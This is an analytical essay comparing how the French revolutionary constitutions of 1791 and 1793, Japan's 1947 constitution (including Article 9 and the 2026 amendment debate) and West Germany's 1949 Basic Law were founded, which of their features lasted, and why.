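The Assembly took over the Church's land in 1789 to pay the state's debts. In 1790 it redrew the dioceses, let voters choose priests and bishops, and required the clergy to swear loyalty to the new order. About half of the parish priests refused, and the pope condemned the reform. Many villages now had one priest the state recognised and another the parishioners preferred. The Assembly left most of this reform in ordinary law, where a later legislature could repeal it. But the constitution guaranteed clerical pay and the citizens' right to elect or choose their clergy, so part of the dispute continued under the new regime.

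Louis tried to escape on the night of 20 June 1791, leaving behind a declaration that repudiated much of what he had agreed to since 1789. Local people stopped him at Varennes, near the eastern frontier. The deputies had nearly finished a constitution that needed a king, and many of them feared a republic more than they distrusted Louis. They suspended him but claimed that he had been abducted. In July the national guard shot dead dozens of people who had gathered in Paris to petition against his return. The deputies restored him when he accepted the constitution in September.

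In November and December 1791 Louis vetoed decrees against nobles who had emigrated and priests who had refused the oath. In April 1792 he proposed war with Austria and the deputies voted for it, as the constitution required. He hoped that defeat would restore his authority, while many of them hoped that war would expose him as a traitor.

The army did badly. In June Louis vetoed two emergency measures, one to deport priests who had refused the oath and another to station 20,000 provincial guards near Paris. In late July the commander of the invading Prussian and Austrian forces threatened to destroy the city if anyone harmed the royal family. On 3 August Pétion, now mayor of Paris, brought the legislature a petition from nearly all of the city's districts to depose the king. The deputies were still hesitating a week later, when armed Parisians and provincial guards stormed the palace. The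 legislature then suspended Louis and invited the people to elect a National Convention, in an election where most adult men could vote. The Convention abolished the monarchy in September.

### How much of the failure lay in the design

A legislature and an executive that disagree about a war need a way to resolve the disagreement. In many systems, one of them can force an election or a change of ministers, but the 1791 constitution allowed neither. Overriding the June vetoes would have taken until 1795, and amending the constitution until 1801.

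The deputies could also have declared that the king had abdicated. The constitution gave three grounds: refusing or retracting his oath, leading an army against the nation or failing to formally oppose an army acting in his name, and leaving the kingdom without returning when summoned. The enemy did claim to be acting for Louis, but he had publicly disowned the threat against Paris, and people did not trust one another to judge whether that was enough. None of the grounds covered a king who wrecked the war effort with lawful vetoes.

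The design therefore explains much of why the conflict ended in an insurrection, but it is a much weaker explanation of why the conflict came so soon. The religious split came from a policy, and the war came from decisions that both sides made. The deputies had also entrusted the executive to the king, who had already repudiated their work in writing. A quick revision procedure might have let the legislature abolish the veto in the spring of 1792, since the king could not block a revision, but France would probably have become a republic anyway. The effect of barring the constitution's drafters from the new legislature is harder to judge. Some of them would have opposed the war, as Robespierre did from outside, though the vote for it was nearly unanimous.

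The founding was fragile in an unusual way because the shock most likely to end it, open disloyalty by the king, had happened at Varennes before the constitution was complete.

### The constitution of 1793

The Convention wrote its constitution in a few weeks in June 1793, just after an armed crowd had forced it to arrest its leading moderates. Much of the country was in revolt, and the new constitution was partly meant to show the provinces that Paris did not intend to rule them by force.

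The 1793 constitution was far more democratic than that of 1791. Under the text reproduced in Amis de Robespierre's *Acte constitutionnel*, men could vote at 21 without paying any tax, and the legislature could only propose laws. A proposal took effect after forty days unless, in more than half of the départements (the districts created by the Revolution), a tenth of the local voters' assemblies objected. Elections were annual, and a council of 24 replaced the king. An editor's introduction to the accompanying *Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen* points to its greater emphasis on welfare. Under Article 21, society owes its poorer members either work or the means to live. The declaration also includes rights to education and to revolt against a government that violates the people's rights.

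Article 28 says that a people always has the right to change its constitution, and that "one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws". The philosopher Condorcet had included almost the same sentence in a draft a few months earlier, adding that hereditary office was absurd and tyrannical. The amendment procedure followed the principle closely. If a tenth of the local assemblies in more than half of the départements asked for a revision, the legislature had to let all the assemblies vote on whether to call a new convention. There was no waiting period, although two years earlier another assembly had tried to put off all change until 1801.

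About 1.8 million people voted for the constitution that summer and fewer than 20,000 against it, out of perhaps six or seven million eligible voters. The voting was mostly public, often by voice, and the government was already arresting its opponents. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how many people opposed the constitution, though they are still reasonable evidence that it had wide support.

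On 10 October 1793 the Convention decreed that government would remain "revolutionary until the peace". This suspended the constitution before anyone had held an election under it. The Convention and its committees kept power, and the Convention could also decide how long to go on fighting. In May 1795 a hungry crowd broke into its hall demanding bread and the constitution of 1793. The deputies instead adopted a third constitution, with two chambers and a tax qualification for voting. They did this while France was still at war, and it was not at peace with all its enemies until 1802.

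Popular approval could not bring the constitution of 1793 into force when the people already in power preferred to wait, so nobody can say how well it would have worked.

### What outlived both texts

Pierré-Caps (2018), in *Cours de Droit constitutionnel*, counts at least thirteen French constitutions between 1789 and 1958, lasting twelve years on average. Without the constitution of 1875, which lasted 65 years, the average falls to eight years and four months. Yet much revolutionary law survived all these changes of regime.

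The Assembly announced the end of the feudal regime in August 1789, though peasants were supposed to buy out many of the dues they owed to their lords. Large numbers stopped paying. In July 1793 the Convention abolished the remaining dues without compensation, and the Bourbon kings who returned in 1814 did not bring them back. They also let the buyers of former Church land keep it, as the constitution of 1791 had guaranteed. Peasants and buyers throughout the country would have fought any attempt to reverse these changes.

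The Revolution may explain only part of this, because feudal obligations were disappearing in much of western Europe. Württemberg, a German state that France never ruled directly, began dismantling its own in 1836. If France would otherwise have waited until then, the Revolution accounts for 43 of the 233 years since 1793, a contingency of about 0.18. The true figure may be higher, because German rulers were partly responding to the French example. In either case, the credit belongs mainly to two decrees rather than to the constitution of 1791, which confirmed a change that was already under way and would have survived without it.

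The départements have lasted too. There were 83 in 1791, replacing the old provinces, and there are about a hundred today, many with nearly the same borders. Napoleon found them as useful as the elected councils of 1790 had, and he put an appointed prefect in charge of each.

The constitution of 1791 also promised a single code of civil law for the whole country. France had hundreds of local customs, and Roman law applied in much of the south. The revolutionary assemblies failed to agree on a code, and Napoleon enacted one in 1804. It kept equality before the law and free ownership of land, but placed wives under their husbands' authority and made divorce harder than it had been in the 1790s. The code is still in force, though legislators have rewritten much of it, especially the family law.

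The Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen, which the Assembly adopted in August 1789, opened the 1791 constitution but then had no legal standing for most of the next century and a half, while successive governments censored newspapers and restricted associations. The preamble to the 1958 constitution refers to the Declaration (Conseil constitutionnel, *Constitution de 1958*), but most lawyers at first regarded the preamble as a statement of ideals. In July 1971 the Conseil constitutionnel relied on it to strike down part of a bill that would have let officials delay the registration of new associations. The preamble, and the Declaration with it, has bound legislators ever since. The Declaration was revived more than it persisted, though the revival was possible only because people had kept returning to the text.

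### French law in Germany

French armies also took these reforms abroad, so the reforms' effects can be studied separately from those of the French constitutions. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) compares 19 German territories. France or its satellite states ruled eight of them for three to nineteen years, and introduced the civil code, abolished the guilds (which controlled entry to most trades) and ended feudal obligations. The paper argues that this comes close to an experiment, because the French chose territory for defensive and ideological reasons and could not have known where industry would later grow.

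Their measure of prosperity is urbanisation, the percentage of people living in towns of more than 5,000. They estimate the following equation for territory *j* in year *t*:

urbanisation(*j*, *t*) = year effect(*t*) + territory effect(*j*) + α(*t*) × years of French rule(*j*) + controls + error

The year effect captures growth common to all the territories, and the territory effect captures permanent differences between them. The coefficient α(*t*) then measures the extra percentage points of urbanisation associated with each year of French rule, relative to 1700. The table gives the main results for the 13 territories west of the Elbe, where the comparison is fairest.

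| Year | Urbanisation without French rule (%) | Urbanisation with French rule (%) | α(*t*), with standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 7.66 | 8.09 | −0.491 (0.249) |
| 1800 | 8.45 | 11.75 | −0.247 (0.225) |
| 1850 | 12.38 | 14.97 | −0.160 (0.250) |
| 1875 | 22.22 | 28.67 | 0.402 (0.326) |
| 1900 | 35.60 | 43.55 | 0.634 (0.408) |

The estimate for 1900 implies that nineteen years of French rule added 12 percentage points (19 × 0.634). The effect appears only after 1850, which fits the paper's explanation that the reforms mattered once there were new industries for people to enter. The paper also uses French rule to predict how long each territory had had the reforms, then estimates the effect of the reforms themselves and finds that it is also large and positive.

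These estimates are imprecise. None of the three after 1800 is statistically significant on its own in the main test. Together they just miss the usual 5 per cent threshold (*p* = 0.053), and they miss it by a wide margin when small territories count as much as large ones (*p* = 0.46). Adjusting for how far east a territory lies makes the effect larger and clearer.

Coal is an obvious alternative explanation. Acemoglu and colleagues get a similar but less certain estimate when they exclude the Ruhr coalfield, but the Rhineland, which had the longest French rule, also had coal around Aachen and the Saar. Prussian government is another possible explanation. Prussia acquired four of the eight French-ruled territories by 1815 and none of the five western territories used for comparison, so the main test can't easily separate its effects from those of French reforms. With Prussia's eastern provinces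 added to the comparison group, the result holds in the population-weighted version. The study is decent evidence against Friedrich Hayek's view that institutions have to evolve and that nobody can successfully design them, but weaker evidence that French law made Germany richer.

After Napoleon's defeat, the old rulers returned to Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel and repealed most of the reforms. The Rhineland went to Prussia, whose government was inclined to reform, and the businessmen and officials who had risen there under French rule fought successfully to keep the French civil and commercial codes. The civil code remained in force until a common German code replaced it in 1900, 86 years after the French had left.

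## Japan, 1947

Japan has never amended its constitution, which took effect on 3 May 1947, even though American officers wrote the first draft in 1946 and the occupation ended in 1952. The Rhineland similarly kept an occupier's civil code.

General Douglas MacArthur ran the occupation as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers. The surrender terms, set out in the Potsdam Declaration, required Japan to remove the obstacles to democracy. One obstacle was the constitution of 1889, which made the emperor sovereign and put the army and navy under his command, beyond the control of the Diet, Japan's parliament.

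### A week of drafting

The Japanese cabinet asked a committee under Joji Matsumoto, one of its ministers, to revise the constitution. On 1 February 1946 the *Mainichi* newspaper published a leaked draft and criticised it as too conservative. The translation in *Constitutional Investigation Committee Provisional Draft Published in the Mainichi Shimbun* (1946) shows why, since the emperor would still exercise "the rights of sovereignty".

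MacArthur had reason to hurry because the Far Eastern Commission, which included the Soviet Union and other Allies, would start work on 26 February and limit his authority over constitutional reform. According to the National Diet Library's *Formulation of the GHQ Draft and Response of the Japanese Government*, Courtney Whitney, who headed the Government Section at MacArthur's headquarters, used the leak to argue that MacArthur was free to act until the commission set a policy.

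On 3 February MacArthur gave Whitney three requirements, which the National Diet Library reproduces. The emperor would stay at the head of the state, but the constitution would define his powers, and he would use them in line with the will of the people. Japan would renounce war, "even for preserving its own security", and would never have armed forces. The "feudal system" would end, along with most privileges of the nobility.

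Eight committees of Whitney's staff began work the next day under orders of secrecy, and MacArthur had their draft by the evening of 10 February. The National Diet Library notes that the draft barred any future amendment limiting or cancelling the freedoms it guaranteed, a provision that had already divided the drafters. MacArthur ordered that provision removed, so Japan has no explicit eternity clause. The final text does call fundamental rights "eternal and inviolate", and many Japanese scholars think this rules out some amendments anyway.

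Matsumoto submitted his proposal on 8 February, unaware that the Americans were writing their own. He and Shigeru Yoshida, the foreign minister, expected to discuss it when Whitney called on 13 February. According to the National Diet Library's *Record of Events on 13 February 1946*, which three American officers signed, Whitney instead called the Japanese proposal "wholly unacceptable", handed over the American draft and went out into the garden while the ministers spent about forty minutes reading it.

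When Whitney came back, he told the Japanese officials that MacArthur had been defending the emperor against pressure to investigate him as a war criminal, but was "not omnipotent". Whitney said that accepting the new constitution would make the emperor "practically unassailable". MacArthur did not require the cabinet to adopt the draft, he added, but would put its principles to the people himself if the cabinet refused. Matsumoto questioned only one provision, the single-chamber parliament. Whitney was willing to discuss it, and Japan ended up with two chambers. According to the National Diet Library, Matsumoto's notes of the meeting do not differ from the American record in any major respect.

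The cabinet decided on 22 February to accept the American draft. Its officials finished a Japanese version on 2 March, and the Government Section then revised it with one of them in a session that ran overnight and into the afternoon of 5 March. The next day the cabinet published an outline of the draft as its own. This surprised Washington and angered the Far Eastern Commission. The Commission asked MacArthur to postpone the general election of 10 April so that voters would have time to consider the proposal, but he refused.

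### What the Diet changed

Women voted for the first time in that election, and the new Diet debated the bill from June to October. Most of the bargaining took place in a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that met in private. The National Diet Library's *Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet* gives the vote on 24 August as 421 to 8. The House of Peers, an unelected chamber that the bill would abolish, made further changes. The Evening Star's *Japanese House votes 342-5 for constitution banning armed force* (1946) reported that the lower house accepted these on 7 October by 342 to 5, with four Communists among the opponents.

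The Diet stated more clearly that sovereignty lay with the people, guaranteed universal suffrage and required ministers to be civilians, but the Far Eastern Commission had wanted all three changes and MacArthur's headquarters had passed on its wishes. The right to "minimum standards of wholesome and cultured living" is better evidence of Japanese authorship, because Socialist members proposed it and the American draft contained no counterpart.

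### Was it imposed?

Hook and McCormack call the American draft a "virtual ultimatum" whose central principles were not negotiable. Whitney's words about the emperor support that description, even though MacArthur had already advised Washington against prosecuting him and the danger of prosecution came from other Allies. The occupation also censored the press, and John Dower's history *Embracing Defeat* describes how the censors suppressed references to the constitution's American authorship. *Legislative Process* explains that people who think the Americans forced the constitution on Japan therefore doubt that either the Diet or the public approved it in any meaningful way. Yoshida, by then prime minister, wrote privately to his father-in-law that the text had a number of imperfections but that there was no alternative to accepting it.

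Other historians stress the proposals the Japanese had already made. In December 1945 the Constitution Investigation Association, a private group of scholars and journalists, published an outline that gave sovereignty to the people and left the emperor with ceremonial duties. Milo Rowell, who later helped write the American draft, commented on the outline in January. Shoichi Koseki's *The Birth of Japan's Postwar Constitution* treats the outline as an influence on that draft.

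Law (2013) argues in *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution* that MacArthur overrode Japan's leaders but offered the public roughly what it wanted. MacArthur did this through "agenda control", deciding which text the Diet would consider. In *Three Popular Misconceptions About the Japanese Constitution*, Law says that polls before and after adoption favoured a symbolic emperor, a stronger Diet and better protection of rights. The American draft contained all three, while Matsumoto's contained none. When MacArthur suggested a referendum soon after adoption, Yoshida's government declined, saying the public was "diametrically opposed" to any revision.

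Polls taken after March 1946 are weak evidence, because censorship kept people from reading about the American role. The hostile reaction to the leaked draft is better evidence, because it came before any American text existed. It supports Law's argument about the emperor and the Diet, but not about the renunciation of war, which is missing from his list of reforms that the polls favoured. MacArthur later said that Kijuro Shidehara, then prime minister, had suggested renouncing war to him, and historians still disagree about whether to believe this.

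The constitution's legal basis was also puzzling, because it made the people sovereign but was adopted as an amendment to the emperor's own constitution. The constitutional scholar Toshiyoshi Miyazawa answered with the theory of an "August Revolution". He argued that Japan had already transferred sovereignty to the people by accepting the Potsdam Declaration in August 1945, so they held constituent power when the Diet voted. This theory gives the constitution a democratic origin, but it relies on a surrender that nobody voted on. Mori (2017) thinks the contradiction remains, because the constitution that brought democracy to Japan did not come from the Japanese people, and conservatives still do not regard it as theirs.

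*We, the Japanese People* (2018) more convincingly describes the founding as a seizure of power by a short-lived alliance between the occupiers and part of the Japanese people. The cabinet had little choice. Voters got a constitution closer to their wishes than the one their own government had offered, but never had the chance to reject it. The constitution did not apply in Okinawa, which was under American military rule until 1972.

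### Why nobody has amended it

Under Article 96, two-thirds of all the members of each house must propose an amendment, and a majority of voters must then approve it in a referendum. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed for most of the years since its founding in 1955, has always wanted to revise the constitution. For decades the Socialists and their allies held enough seats to block an amendment. The Diet did not pass a law on how to hold the referendum until 2007.

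The two-thirds rule does less to explain why the constitution remained unamended after the 2016 upper-house election, which left parties open to revision with two-thirds of both houses. They still proposed no amendment, because they disagreed about what to change and could not count on winning the referendum. In Law's view, the referendum is the important hurdle. He thinks Article 96 is not too difficult to satisfy when the public wants an amendment, and that the Japanese public has not wanted the ones on offer.

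*What's Unique about the Japanese Constitution?* (2015), by Kenneth Mori McElwain and Christian Winkler, offers a different explanation, that the constitution has lasted partly because it settled so little. The paper compares the text with other national constitutions and finds that it lists many rights but is short and contains unusually little about how political institutions work. The constitution leaves the electoral system, for instance, to ordinary law. The Diet could therefore replace the whole system for electing the lower house in 1994 without a constitutional amendment, and it lowered the voting age from 20 to 18 in the same way in 2015. The United States had needed an amendment to lower its voting age to 18 in 1971.

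This explanation works well for elections and much less well for the armed forces, on which the constitution is anything but vague.

### Article 9

The first paragraph of Article 9 renounces war and the threat or use of force as a means of settling international disputes. The second says that Japan will never maintain "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential". Japan has all three kinds of force. Their equipment includes warships, modern fighter jets and, according to Report.az's *Japan's coalition opens talks on constitutional status of armed forces* (2026), mobile missiles with a range of up to 1,000 kilometres.

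The drafting of Article 9 left room to argue that Japan could keep forces for defence. Whitney's staff dropped MacArthur's phrase about renouncing war even for Japan's own security. The Diet subcommittee under Hitoshi Ashida then added "In order to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph" to the start of the second paragraph, so the ban can be read as covering only forces meant for settling international disputes. The rule that ministers must be civilians also supports this reading, since a country without soldiers would hardly need it. It is weak evidence, however, because the first Japanese wording excluded people with military experience, which would have applied to Japan's many former officers in 1946.

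Governments since then have changed the meaning of the article in steps.

| Year | Event | Official reading of Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Yoshida defends the bill in the Diet | Japan gives up even wars of self-defence |
| 1950 | MacArthur orders a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men as American troops leave for Korea | The reserve is a police force |
| 1954 | The Diet creates the Self-Defence Forces | The minimum force needed for self-defence is not "war potential" |
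| 1972 | The government sets out its view on helping allies | Japan may fight only if someone attacks Japan itself |
| 2014 | Shinzo Abe's cabinet reinterprets the article | Japan may also fight when an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's survival |
| 2015 | The Diet passes laws to carry out the new reading | As in 2014 |

Abe would have preferred an amendment, but a cabinet decision needed neither a two-thirds vote nor a referendum. The decision set three conditions for using force: the attack must put the basic rights of the Japanese people in clear danger, there must be no other adequate response, and Japan must use no more force than necessary. In June 2015 three constitutional scholars, including the one the LDP had invited, told a Diet commission that the bills were unconstitutional. The Diet passed them anyway. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Self-Defence Forces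 themselves are constitutional.

Formal persistence is therefore complete, but the literal ban on armed forces has had no functional persistence since 1954 at the latest. Article 9 as a whole is not a "zombie" provision, the legal term for a clause that everyone formally respects but that no longer does anything. For sixty years it gave opponents of military action abroad a legal argument that governments had to answer, and the conditions of 2014 show that Abe still had to answer it. But the rule that people obeyed was that Japan may use force only to defend itself. Officials worked it out in the 1950s, and it lasted much better than the rule MacArthur had dictated.

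### The amendment effort in late 2026

*Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* (Sakaiya, 2026) reports that the LDP won two-thirds of the lower house on its own in February 2026. The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wants an amendment proposal "in sight" by the party's convention in February 2027. But the LDP and its coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, lack even a simple majority in the upper house, so they need opposition votes to reach two-thirds there.

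The LDP and its partner also disagree about how to amend Article 9. Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) explains that the LDP would keep the article and add a clause mentioning the Self-Defence Forces, while its partner would delete the second paragraph and provide for a national defence force. Lawmakers have made more progress on an emergency clause that could extend their terms or let the cabinet issue decrees during a disaster or an attack. They have a draft outline, but the LDP has not pressed ahead with a committee to write the articles.

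At an upper-house hearing on 4 November, an LDP member called it "extremely abnormal" that the Japanese people had never had a say on whether the constitution needed revision, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026). Indeed, no Japanese voter has ever taken part in a constitutional referendum. But the public does not seem impatient for one. Sakaiya cites a spring 2026 poll in which 60 per cent supported adding the Self-Defence Forces to the text, but in another poll only 1 per cent named the constitution as the top political priority. He suggests that many voters see no need for an amendment because security policy works without one. In a 2022 poll, 78 per cent said that the Self-Defence Forces did not violate the constitution.

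The coalition already plans to revise Japan's main security documents by the end of 2026, and Xinhua's *Japan's ruling coalition to discuss year-end security policy revision* (2026) lists nuclear-powered submarines among the subjects. Each successful reinterpretation of Article 9 weakens the practical case for amending it, so the flexibility that left part of the article without force has also helped preserve its wording.

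### What held, and what was likely anyway

The last column is again a judgement. It assumes that Japan was still defeated and occupied, but that the Japanese cabinet wrote the constitution with comments from the Allies.

| Feature | What became of it | Without the 1947 constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Emperor without political power | Held | Weaker powers were likely; a purely symbolic role was less so |
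| Cabinet responsible to an elected Diet | Held | Likely; the surrender terms pointed that way |
| Women's right to vote | Held | Already law before the American draft |
| Equal rights for husbands and wives | Held in the text; the Diet rewrote family law to match | Likely much later |
| Courts can strike down laws | Held, but the Supreme Court has seldom done so | Doubtful |
| No armed forces | Reinterpreted by 1954 | Temporary disarmament was certain; a permanent ban was unlikely |
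| Force only in defence of Japan | Held until 2014, then loosened | Partly likely, since the public was tired of war |

Most of the move to parliamentary government would probably have happened under any constitution the Allies would accept. The founding settled this question, and even politicians who reject the constitution's origins have competed for office under its rules ever since. The emperor's position depended more on timing. If MacArthur had waited a month, he would have had to share the decision with a commission, some of whose members wanted to put the emperor on trial.

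Article 9 is the hardest entry to judge. A Japanese cabinet would almost certainly not have written it, which makes the text highly contingent. But West Germany also confined its armed forces to defence for decades without such a clause, so Japan's restraint owed something to defeat and to dependence on the United States.

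## West Germany, 1949

The occupying powers set terms for a new constitution in both Japan and Germany, but in Germany they left the drafting to local politicians, who did not want to call the document a constitution. On 1 July 1948, a week into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the American, British and French military governors gave three papers, the Frankfurt Documents, to the heads of the eleven West German state governments. The first, published by German History in Documents and Images as *Authorization for Convocation of a Constituent Assembly in the Trizone*, authorised an assembly to draft a democratic and federal constitution that guaranteed individual rights. Each state would hold a referendum, and approval by two-thirds of the states would bind them all, whereas the American states that had not ratified in 1788 stayed outside. The third paper kept foreign policy and several other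 powers in Allied hands. It also let the governors take back full power in an emergency or to enforce the new constitution.

The state leaders feared that a West German constitution would make the division of the country permanent. Their reply, *The "Koblenz Decisions" of the West German Minister Presidents* (German History in Documents and Images), postponed a constitution "until a solution for all of Germany is possible". They offered a "basic law" instead, drafted by a Parliamentary Council that the state parliaments would elect. They also opposed referendums. *The Frankfurt Documents* (Kadelbach 2023) recounts that the Americans thought omitting referendums would weaken the document's legitimacy. The state leaders agreed to hold them if the Allies insisted, but the Allies did not.

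### Nine months in Bonn

Experts from the state governments met on Herrenchiemsee, an island in a Bavarian lake, and wrote a draft of 149 articles in two weeks that August. Party leaders mostly disliked it. Griepenburg (1986) thinks they suspected the state leaders of trying to pre-empt the Council. The Council still used many of the draft's ideas.

The Parliamentary Council opened in Bonn on 1 September 1948. According to the Bundestag's *Der Parlamentarische Rat und das Grundgesetz*, the Christian Democrats (with their Bavarian allies, the CSU) and the Social Democrats each had 27 of its 65 votes, so neither could dictate the text. Members argued longest about the second chamber. Some wanted a senate of independent figures, with equal numbers from each state. The Council settled on the Bundesrat, in which the state governments themselves vote on federal laws.

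The Allies intervened several times, mainly because they thought the draft gave the federal government too much power. France wanted that government to depend on payments from the states, as the American Congress had before 1787. The Social Democrats refused to give way, and the Allies eventually accepted a revised draft. Kadelbach reports the usual view that the revisions were slight.

The Council adopted the Basic Law on 8 May 1949 by 53 votes to 12, and the military governors approved it four days later. Six of the eight CSU members had voted against it. DBB NRW (2024), a civil service union's magazine, explains that the CSU wanted more independence for the states and was losing supporters to a new Bavarian party. Bavaria's parliament rejected the Basic Law for the same reasons, but resolved to accept it as binding if two-thirds of the states ratified it. The other ten states all ratified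 it, so Bavaria could protest without having to leave.

In a March 1949 poll, only 21 per cent of West Germans said they were very interested in the new constitution, and 40 per cent said they were not interested at all.

### Why it was only a basic law

Carlo Schmid, a Social Democratic lawyer who chaired the Council's main committee, gave the fullest argument for avoiding the word "constitution". In *Die Rede des Prof. Dr. Carlo Schmid zum Grundgesetz für die Bundesrepublik*, Schmid (1948) defined a constitution as a free people's decision about the form and content of its political life. The Germans were not free to decide, because the Allies had prescribed some of the contents and would have to approve the rest. He also thought that one part of a people could not exercise a sovereignty that belonged to the whole. His argument applied Sieyès's theory of constituent power to an occupied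 and divided Germany.

The Council could therefore only organise what Schmid called a fragment of a state. He wanted the Basic Law to name the event that would end it, so that a future constitution would not have to come about by amendment. Article 146 provided that the Basic Law would lapse on the day a constitution freely adopted by the German people took effect. Unlike the South African interim constitution of 1993, it set no date and made nobody responsible for starting the process.

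### Changing a government

The Weimar constitution of 1919 had a directly elected president who could appoint chancellors and rule by emergency decree. Its parliament could dismiss a government without agreeing on another. The Basic Law created a largely ceremonial president, chosen by federal and state politicians. Article 67 provides for a constructive vote of no confidence, under which the Bundestag, the elected chamber, can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor with a majority of all its members.

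The opposition has tried the constructive vote of no confidence twice. In April 1972 it fell two votes short of replacing Willy Brandt, and East German intelligence had bribed at least one opposition deputy. In October 1982 the small Free Democratic Party changed sides, and the Bundestag replaced Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl by 256 votes to 235. France in 1792 had no lawful way to settle such a conflict.

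The constructive vote of no confidence can keep a chancellor in office, but it doesn't give him a majority to govern with. Willy Brandt survived such a vote in 1972, failed to pass his budget the next day, and had to arrange an early election. Few Weimar governments had fallen to a formal vote of no confidence, since most broke up when coalition partners left. Weakening the presidency was probably a more important change than the new voting rule.

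### The Constitutional Court and the eternity clause

The Federal Constitutional Court opened in Karlsruhe in 1951. It can strike down federal and state laws, and anyone who believes that the state has violated their basic rights can bring a complaint to the court. In 1961 it stopped Adenauer, the first chancellor and former president of the Council, from setting up a federally controlled television company, because broadcasting was a matter for the states. He told the Bundestag that his cabinet considered the judgment wrong, but he gave up the company.

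The Court also guards the eternity clause, Article 79(3). Two-thirds of both chambers can amend most of the Basic Law, but no amendment may affect three things:

- the division of the country into states
- the states' participation, in principle, in making federal law
- the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the separation of powers.

The clause protects principles rather than particular institutions, so it did not prevent three south-western states from merging in 1952.

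The Council was thinking of March 1933, when the Weimar parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The act got the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, with Communist deputies under arrest and Nazi stormtroopers filling the building. An eternity clause would have made the act unlawful. The clause would hardly have stopped Hitler, but many judges and officials served him partly because his power looked legal, and some might have hesitated without that excuse. Such a clause can help only if judges and officials are willing to refuse orders.

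In 1998 the Bundestag amended the Basic Law to let the police bug private homes. Opponents argued that this violated human dignity. In 2004 the Court upheld the amendment by reading it narrowly, so that the police may not record the most intimate part of private life. It also struck down much of the law that implemented the amendment. Two judges would have annulled the amendment itself. The Court has never annulled an amendment under Article 79(3), so the clause has mostly affected how judges read amendments.

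An eternity clause is odd in a provisional document. The usual explanation is that Article 79(3) binds the politicians who amend the Basic Law, while Article 146 leaves the people free to replace it. Lawyers still disagree about whether a replacement would have to respect the principles that Article 79(3) protects.

### Party bans

Schmid asked the Council whether a democracy owed equal freedom to people who meant to abolish it. He thought anyone who believed in democracy needed "the courage to be intolerant" towards them. Germans call this militant democracy. Under Article 21, a party is unconstitutional if it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", or endangers the existence of the Federal Republic. Only the government, the Bundestag or the Bundesrat can apply for a ban, and only the Constitutional Court can impose one.

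The Court first used this power in October 1952, against the Socialist Reich Party. Former Nazis had founded the party in 1949, and it won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony in 1951. The Court dissolved it, took away its seats and forbade successor organisations. The Court also defined the free democratic basic order, which includes human rights, an independent judiciary, competing parties and the right to form an opposition.

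The government had applied for a ban on the Communist Party at about the same time, but the Court took until August 1956 to grant it. By then the party posed little threat. Its share of the vote had fallen from 5.7 per cent in 1949, according to PolitPro's *Election result*, to 2.2 per cent in 1953. Courts convicted several thousand people of communist political offences in the 1950s and 1960s, some of them for activities that most democracies allow.

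The Court later raised the standard for banning a party. In 2017 it found that the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party, had unconstitutional aims, but refused to ban it because it was too weak to have any prospect of achieving them. The Communist Party, banned in 1956, would probably have survived under that test. The newer standard is fairer to small parties, but it allows a ban only once a party has enough voters to make the ban dangerous.

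### What made it hold

The Basic Law at first had outside enforcers, the Allies, who could resume full power until the occupation ended in May 1955. They kept some emergency rights until 1968, when the Bundestag amended the Basic Law to create West German emergency powers. Several hundred thousand Allied troops also stayed in the country. A party that tried to overthrow the new order in the early 1950s would have faced those troops, so compliance with the Basic Law in those years is poor evidence that it was well designed.

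The economy also grew by about 8 per cent a year in the 1950s, and unemployment fell from about 11 per cent to about 1 per cent. This helped West Germany absorb some eight million refugees and expellees from the east, who could otherwise have supported a radical party in large numbers. The Soviet Union made communism unattractive too. In a survey in the summer of 1948, about 95 per cent of respondents said they would rather live in a free, democratic West Germany than under communist rule.

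A better test came after growth stalled in 1966 and 1967. The NPD entered several state parliaments and won 4.3 per cent in the federal election of 1969, but it got no seats because a party normally needs 5 per cent. The Parliamentary Council had opposed such a threshold, but the state leaders put it into the first electoral law. One of the most effective barriers to extreme parties was therefore ordinary law. The bans probably mattered less, although the 1952 ban removed a growing party that might have attracted more former Nazis.

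### Attachment came late

The best-known evidence on what West Germans thought of their institutions comes from a five-country survey, the *Civic Culture Study, 1959-1960* (Almond and Verba 1992). In June and July 1959, interviewers asked 955 West Germans what they were proud of in their country. Only 7 per cent named its political institutions, compared with 46 per cent in Britain and 85 per cent in the United States. The political scientist David Conradt followed the answers when later surveys repeated the question.

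| Proud of | 1959 | 1978 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political institutions | 7% | 31% | 51% |
| The economy | 33% | 40% | 50% |

The question was open-ended, so a low figure does not show hostility; people may have thought of something else first. But another series of polls suggests that contentment came before pride. In 1951, about 2 per cent of respondents said Germany was better off then than at any other time in the century. The share rose to 42 per cent in 1959 and 81 per cent in 1970. In 1959, then, many West Germans were content with the present, but few credited the constitution.

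West Germans' pride in their political institutions kept rising after 1973, even though growth was much slower. By then they had also seen power change hands peacefully, in 1969. Prosperity probably protected the Basic Law long enough for people to come to trust it through experience. If so, a severe depression would have been far more dangerous in the 1950s than in the 1980s.

### The founding that was not held in 1990

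When East Germany's communist government collapsed in 1989, the Basic Law offered two routes to unity. Under Article 23, other parts of Germany could join the Federal Republic and come under its existing constitution, as the Saarland had done in 1957. Under Article 146, all Germans could adopt a new one.

The parties that favoured quick accession won East Germany's only free parliamentary election, in March 1990. In August its parliament voted by 294 to 62 to join West Germany under Article 23 on 3 October. The unification treaty repealed that article, which signalled to Poland in particular that Germany had no further territory to claim. The treaty kept Article 146 but added that the Basic Law now applied to the entire German people.

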